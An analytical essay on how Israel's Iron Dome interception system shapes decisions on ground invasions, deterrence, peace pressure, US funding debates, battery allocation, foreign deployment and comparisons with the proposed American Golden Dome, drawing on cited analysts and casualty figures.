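Most arguments about how rocket and mortar interception changes a conflict are about Israel, because it has used Iron Dome in every round of fighting since 2011. C-RAM never caused a similar debate, probably because it protects military bases rather than voters' homes.

Supporters say Iron Dome gives leaders time and makes ground invasions less necessary, while critics say it removes the pressure to settle the conflict. People on both sides disagree about whether it deters attacks, and American politicians argue about whether Israel should depend on American money for it. These claims are hard to test because nobody can observe how the same war would have gone without Iron Dome.

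### Time to decide

In March 2012, armed groups in Gaza fired more than 250 rockets, missiles and mortar shells, and the Israeli government had to consider ground action, according to *Invest in Iron Dome for Peace* (Oren, 2012). Michael Oren, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, later explained in *The Almost Impenetrable Dome* that he had reasoned an invasion of Gaza would kill more Palestinians than unopposed rockets would kill Israelis. He also admitted that this argument had become less convincing.

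The fighting of November 2012 fits his argument. Armed groups fired about 1,500 rockets in eight days, and Israel responded with air strikes and then accepted a ceasefire. A month later, Uzi Rubin said the interceptors had given Israel the "breathing room needed to avoid ground operations", according to The Washington Institute's *Palestinian Rockets versus Israeli Missiles in the Second Gaza War* (2012). Elizabeth Bartels of the RAND Corporation, who had studied the Gaza campaigns and interviewed Israeli officials, agreed in The Strategy Bridge's *Is Iron Dome a Poisoned Chalice?* (2017) that Iron Dome had eased the pressure to escalate.

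Two things weaken the case that interceptors let Israel avoid a ground invasion. According to one disputed report, interceptors were running short, and if so, the shortage may have hastened the ceasefire. Israel had also fought without invading before it had any interceptors, relying on aircraft and artillery in its 1996 campaign against Hezbollah.

Israel sent troops into Gaza in 2014 and 2023, but neither case refutes the claim that rocket fire alone is less likely to bring on an invasion when most of the rockets fail. In 2014, according to Rubin (2018) in *The Strategic Implications of Effective Population Defense Against Ballistic Missiles*, troops went in to block Hamas's tunnels, and the government never wanted to reoccupy the territory. Bartels adds that leaders took a long time to decide and committed a fairly small force. The invasion of October 2023 followed an attack by gunmen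 who crossed the border on foot, in vehicles and by air, which no rocket defence could have stopped. The fighting of May 2021 supports the claim, since armed groups fired about 4,300 rockets in 11 days and Israel sent no ground troops into Gaza.

Rubin's argument is harder to apply to Lebanon. Israel invaded southern Lebanon in October 2024, after a year of rockets, drones and anti-tank missiles had emptied northern Israeli towns, and Israeli soldiers were fighting there again in 2026. Iron Dome had kept deaths in those towns low, but it could not make them safe enough to live in.

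A government that expects its defences to keep deaths at home low can wait more easily, but it may also find an attack easier to order. David Rodman, a historian of Israel's armed forces, made this point in Small Wars Journal's *Arab Rockets, Iranian Missiles, and Israeli Air Defenses* (2013), and thought that Israel would have fewer qualms about striking Iran's nuclear sites. Israel did strike them in June 2025, though by then it had also badly weakened Hezbollah, which might otherwise have retaliated on Iran's behalf.

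### Less pressure to make peace

Amir Peretz, the defence minister who chose Iron Dome, called it a stopgap and told The Washington Post that only a diplomatic solution would bring "true quiet". Yoav Fromer of Tel Aviv University argued that the system's success would make such a solution seem less urgent, because Israelis could go about their business without one.

The analyst Nathan Thrall, a critic of Israel's treatment of the Palestinians, said that Iron Dome "lowers the perceived cost to Israel of escalating or extending or initiating attacks". Dylan Saba, another critic, argued in the magazine Jewish Currents that with so few Israeli casualties, Israel can fight indefinitely and has little reason to negotiate. Justin K.P. quotes both in *AOC Is An Establishment Fraud*, a partisan blog post.

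Some Israeli hawks also argue that Iron Dome lets Israel put off resolving the conflict. A column in The Jewish Press called it a "fig leaf" that excuses leaders from their duty to protect the state, and one in JNS criticized it for leaving the armed groups intact to fire again. These hawks think Israel would have crushed Hamas without the interceptors, while Saba thinks it would have had to negotiate.

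History before 2011 suggests that the hawks are closer to being right on this point. Rubin lists Israeli offensives in Lebanon in 1982, the 1990s and 2006, and others in Gaza, as responses to rocket fire. Casualties have sometimes pushed Israel to withdraw, as in 2000, when it left southern Lebanon after years of losing soldiers there. But civilian deaths in Israeli towns have usually brought demands for retaliation.

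Iron Dome made rocket fire easier for Israelis to endure, but less so than the critics assume. Few people die, but the sirens still stop work and school. Moshe Arens, a former defence minister, argued that a few hundred simple rockets were enough to end normal life in the south, according to Mosaic's *The Iron Dome Saves Lives, but It Is No Solution* (2018). Michael Armstrong estimates the economic loss during the 2014 war at about $1 billion, or $24 million per day of combat, in The Strategy Bridge's *Are Israeli Operations Against Gaza Rockets Productive?* Rubin concludes that no country can absorb rocket fire forever, even with light casualties.

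Deaths in Gaza allow a rough test. The table compares four campaigns, using rounded United Nations figures for deaths.

| Gaza campaign | Iron Dome in use | Ground invasion | Days | Palestinian deaths | Deaths on the Israeli side | Palestinian deaths per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2008–09 | No | Yes | 23 | 1,400 | 13 | 61 |
| November 2012 | Yes | No | 8 | 170 | 6 | 21 |
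| Summer 2014 | Yes | Yes | 50 | 2,250 | 73 | 45 |
| May 2021 | Yes | No | 11 | 260 | 13 | 24 |

Palestinians died at two to three times the daily rate when Israel invaded as when it fought only from the air. On similar grounds, Naím (2012), in *Lifesaving Missiles*, claimed that Iron Dome had prevented thousands of deaths in Gaza that November. That number looks too high, because the full invasion of 2008–09 killed about 1,400 people, but it is plausible that Iron Dome reduced deaths. At about 23 deaths a day, an air campaign would have to last two months to kill as many people as that invasion. The benefit to Gaza therefore depends on whether interception replaces invasions or just allows longer wars. The 2014 war had both an invasion and the longest bombardment of the four.

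Four campaigns are too few to separate the effect of Iron Dome from changes in Israel's aims, its government or Hamas's arsenal. The war that began in October 2023 also doesn't fit the pattern. It lasted two years before the ceasefire of October 2025 and killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. Interception probably made it easier for Israeli cities to keep working for that long, but Israel would very likely have fought on without it, because Hamas was holding hostages and Israel had set out to destroy Hamas.

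Bartels identifies a different disadvantage for Israel, which is that foreign opinion turns against the campaign when Israelis are safe and Palestinians are dying. One Israeli policymaker told RAND that Israel loses its justification when so few of its people die. Rubin answers that Israel could fix the imbalance only by giving up defence or offence, and that no democracy would do either. But he considers only these extremes. Most of the criticism is about which targets Israel bombs and how many civilians it accepts killing, and a government with good defences has more time to be careful about both.

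Israel imposed the blockade of Gaza in 2007, four years before the first Iron Dome battery was ready, so the system does not explain why the blockade began. It may have helped Israel keep the blockade in place. In 2014 Hamas demanded open borders, an airport and a seaport, but after seven weeks of fighting it accepted a ceasefire without them.

Rubin called that outcome a clear Israeli victory. Bartels reported that analysts feared slow attrition had denied Israel a decisive victory. The attack of October 2023 has made Rubin's verdict harder to defend. Hilkowitz, in a blog post for The Times of Israel, argues that Iron Dome gave Israel years that it wasted believing it could manage Gaza indefinitely. He also blames Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's policy. A leader who wanted to avoid hard choices could have found reasons other than Iron Dome to avoid them.

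Few of the critics want Israel to switch the system off. The Fletcher Forum's *An Iron Roadblock* says that any government would protect its people and that Israel should use its military advantage to negotiate.

### Does it deter?

Rodman argued that interception deters Hamas and Hezbollah because rockets are the main threat they pose. If the rockets fail, he reasoned, they have little to gain from a war in which Israel will do them great damage. In early 2013 he predicted that they would think more carefully before attacking. Hamas and its allies fired three times as many projectiles the next year, and thousands more in 2021 and on one morning in 2023.

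Hezbollah mostly stayed out of the fighting from 2006 until October 2023, but this is weak evidence that Iron Dome deterred it, because the quiet began five years before the system was deployed. Armstrong judged that Israel's offensives between 2005 and 2014 had little or no deterrent effect. In 2018 he noted that Hamas seemed to have been deterred from firing rockets since 2014, though not from building them. Large-scale rocket fire resumed later that year.

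The prices help explain why denial alone doesn't deter. Suppose a quarter of the rockets are heading for a town and the defence stops 90 percent of those. The attacker then has to fire 40 rockets for each hit, instead of four without a defence. At $800 each, a hit costs $32,000, ten times as much but still affordable. The 40 rockets also set off sirens and close schools, which the defence can't prevent.

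Over the first year of the war, Israel stopped 82 percent of the drones sent against it. If half of those that got through hit something of value, attackers needed about 11 drones per hit. At that rate, a drone was several times more likely than a rocket to do damage, which gives armed groups good reason to switch.

Bartels predicted such adaptation in 2017. She pointed out that in 2014 Hamas had used mortars with flight times too short for interception, fired coordinated salvos and enlisted allies in Lebanon, Syria and the Sinai. Rubin replied that countermeasures are neither simple nor cheap, that defenders adapt at least as fast, and that the Palestinians had been trying to find countermeasures since 2011 without visible success. He was right about the rockets of that period, but the attackers eventually found other methods that worked: massed fire during a ground raid, drones on fibre-optic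 cables and warheads that split into bomblets.

Bartels was too pessimistic about Hezbollah. The Israeli plans she cites assumed that it would fire 1,000 to 1,500 rockets a day, but on one of its heaviest days in 2024 it fired about 250. Israeli strikes on Hezbollah's launchers and commanders probably explain much of the difference.

### Who pays

Israel paid to develop Iron Dome and for its first two batteries. The United States gave $1.6 billion for it between 2011 and 2021, and Congress approved another $1 billion in 2022 to replace the interceptors used in May 2021. In April 2024 Congress added $5.2 billion for Iron Dome, David's Sling and Iron Beam together.

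Oren recalls that, in return for its money, Washington demanded production lines in the United States and access to the technology. A congressional committee had complained in 2012 that American taxpayers were about to spend nearly $900 million on a system to which the United States had no rights. Under a later agreement, the share of American funding that went to contractors in the United States rose from 3 percent to 55 percent in 2015.

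Israel could probably have done without the grants. Rubin told the Washington Institute in 2012 that Israel had the money for full production but no time to debate the spending, so American help mattered mainly for speed. Even at the high estimate given earlier, the Tamirs that Israel fired after October 2023 cost less than $600 million a year. Defending against Hezbollah's full arsenal would cost more, an estimated $7 billion to $10 billion according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center.

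Israel would find a shortage of Tamir missiles harder to fix than a shortage of money, because it depends on the United States for some of the missile's parts and assembly. That dependence could give the United States influence over how Israel fights, but there is no well-documented case of an American government withholding Tamirs to change Israeli policy.

Support in Congress has weakened, though the votes are not all about Iron Dome.

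| House of Representatives | Proposal | Votes against the funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2010 | $205 million for Iron Dome | 4 |
| September 2021 | $1 billion to replace interceptors | 9 |
| July 2025 | Amendment to cut $500 million of missile defence | 6 |
| July 2026 | Amendment to cut all $3.3 billion of yearly aid | 104 |

In July 2026, the House voted 314 to 104 against an amendment to a foreign affairs bill. The amendment would have ended U.S. funding for Israel. The Media Line's *House Passes $1.1 Trillion Defense Bill While Israel Aid Faces Growing Opposition* reports that 103 Democrats voted for it, 98 voted against, and 10 voted "present". Desjardins (2026), in *Vote on U.S. aid to Israel exposes sharp divide in Congress*, says that more than half of House Democrats voted to end the funding, but this is true only if the ten who voted "present" are left out. Most of the money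 for missile defence goes through the defence budget, and a week later the House passed a defence bill with $500 million for joint missile defence.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent left-wing Democrat, illustrates the change. She voted "present" on the 2021 funding, signed a 2024 letter supporting a stronger Iron Dome, and opposed the cut proposed in 2025, according to Truthout's *Democrats Are Facing New Political Litmus Test*. Around the end of March 2026 she promised to vote against all military aid to Israel, including defensive weapons. JNS's *AOC promises to vote no on defensive military aid for Israel* reports that she called Iron Dome critical for keeping civilians safe and said Israel could pay for it itself. AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby, responded that making it easier to kill civilians "isn't anti-war or pro-peace".

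Jewish Exponent's *US Funding for Israel's Iron Dome Air Defense System* distinguishes two often confused objections to the funding. J Street, a liberal pro-Israel lobby, wants Israel to buy the system instead of receiving it as aid. Its president, Jeremy Ben-Ami, says that Israel is richer per person than Britain, France or Japan. Others, including Representatives Ilhan Omar and Rashida Tlaib, object because they believe Iron Dome helps Israel bomb others. J Street's proposal would not address this second objection, because Israel would have the same defences if it paid for them itself.

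Israel's leaders say they want to "taper off" American military aid within a decade, according to *AOC reportedly shifts on US aid to Israel* (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, 2026). In early December 2026, six House Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez and Tlaib, demanded that Congress remove from the annual defence bill a provision that would expand military cooperation with Israel, according to *AOC, Tlaib lead Democratic push to block US-Israel defense cooperation* (Benari, 2026).

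### Who gets a battery

In the summer of 2011 Israel had two Iron Dome batteries, and many more towns wanted one. The Eshkol Regional Council, which governs farming communities beside Gaza, asked the High Court to order the government to protect its communities 4.5 to 7 km from the border. They had neither a battery nor the rocket-proof roofs that the state had paid for on homes closer to Gaza.

The government replied that deployment was a military decision and that, with a limited budget, an order to protect one place would leave others exposed. On 8 August three judges, led by the court's president, Dorit Beinisch, rejected the petition. They found the deployment decision reasonable given budgets, operational needs and the changing threat, and declined to choose sites for the army.

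Like Sderot, the nearer villages faced rockets that land too soon to intercept. By the earlier drag-free estimate, a Qassam fired low from the border would reach a village 4.5 km away in about 15 seconds and one 7 km away in about 24. Concrete roofs would therefore probably have protected the nearer villages better than interceptors.

Within two weeks the mayors of several southern cities were competing for the batteries. Bartels notes that the designers meant Iron Dome to protect important military sites and infrastructure, but politicians used it to defend whole populations because Gaza's rockets were few enough to allow it. She doubts that the public would accept a return to the original plan in a bigger war. A government that sends its last interceptors to an air base may be making the right military choice, but it will have to justify that choice to the residents of cities under fire.

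### Batteries abroad

In 2026, during the war with Iran, Israel sent the United Arab Emirates an Iron Dome battery and soldiers to run it, at the request of the country's president, Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador to Israel, confirmed the deployment on 11 May. It was the first time Israel had sent the system to defend another country, and it put Israeli troops in an Arab state that had recognised Israel less than six years earlier.

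The battery's military value is harder to judge, partly because neither government seems to have published its results. Abu Dhabi is more than 200 km from the Iranian mainland, far beyond the range of the short-range rockets Iron Dome was built to stop, so the main targets would have been drones and perhaps cruise missiles. The political signal may have mattered as much as the interceptions, since Israel gave up a battery while Hezbollah was firing at Israeli towns.

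Other countries face threats that would overwhelm Iron Dome. Bartels cites an estimate that North Korea's artillery could fire 500,000 shells an hour at the South, or about 139 a second. At one interceptor per shell, a fully loaded battery would run out in less than a second. Selective engagement would also help much less around Seoul, because few shells would fall on open ground.

### The Golden Dome

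In January 2025 President Donald Trump called for an "Iron Dome for America", a nationwide missile defence that he later renamed the Golden Dome. Supporters pointed to Israel's success against Iran in April 2024, when an Israeli military spokesman claimed that the defences had stopped 99 percent of the drones and missiles. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, estimate that Israel intercepted about 80 to 85 percent of the missiles in Iran's attacks that year. Arrow and other upper-layer systems made most of those interceptions, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well Iron Dome works.

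Fetter and Wright name three advantages that Israel had and the United States would not have against nuclear missiles. One is its small size. Israel covers about 22,000 square km, while the 48 contiguous American states cover about 8 million. Each Iron Dome battery covers 155 square km, so covering those states would take more than 50,000 batteries. A defence with longer-range interceptors needs far fewer sites, but each missile is much more expensive.

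Iran's warheads were also conventional. A defence that stops 85 percent of conventional warheads prevents most of the damage. But if ten nuclear warheads are aimed at ten cities, a defence with an 85 percent chance of stopping each one has only about a 20 percent chance of stopping them all. Even at 99 percent per warhead, there is about a one in ten chance of losing at least one city.

Finally, the Iranian missiles carried no countermeasures such as decoys. An intercontinental missile releases its warhead in space, where there is no air to slow a decoy balloon more than the warhead, so both follow the same path. A radar that predicts impact points would show both heading for the same city, and the defence would have to shoot at both. The warhead also arrives at about 7 km a second, roughly 16 times the launch speed of the 20 km rocket in the earlier examples.

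Fetter and Wright conclude that the Golden Dome is technically unfeasible and strategically misguided. Decoys would also be a problem for a smaller defence against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. The columnist Juliette Kayyem warned in November 2012 that Iron Dome's American admirers were underestimating the difference between small rockets and long-range missiles.
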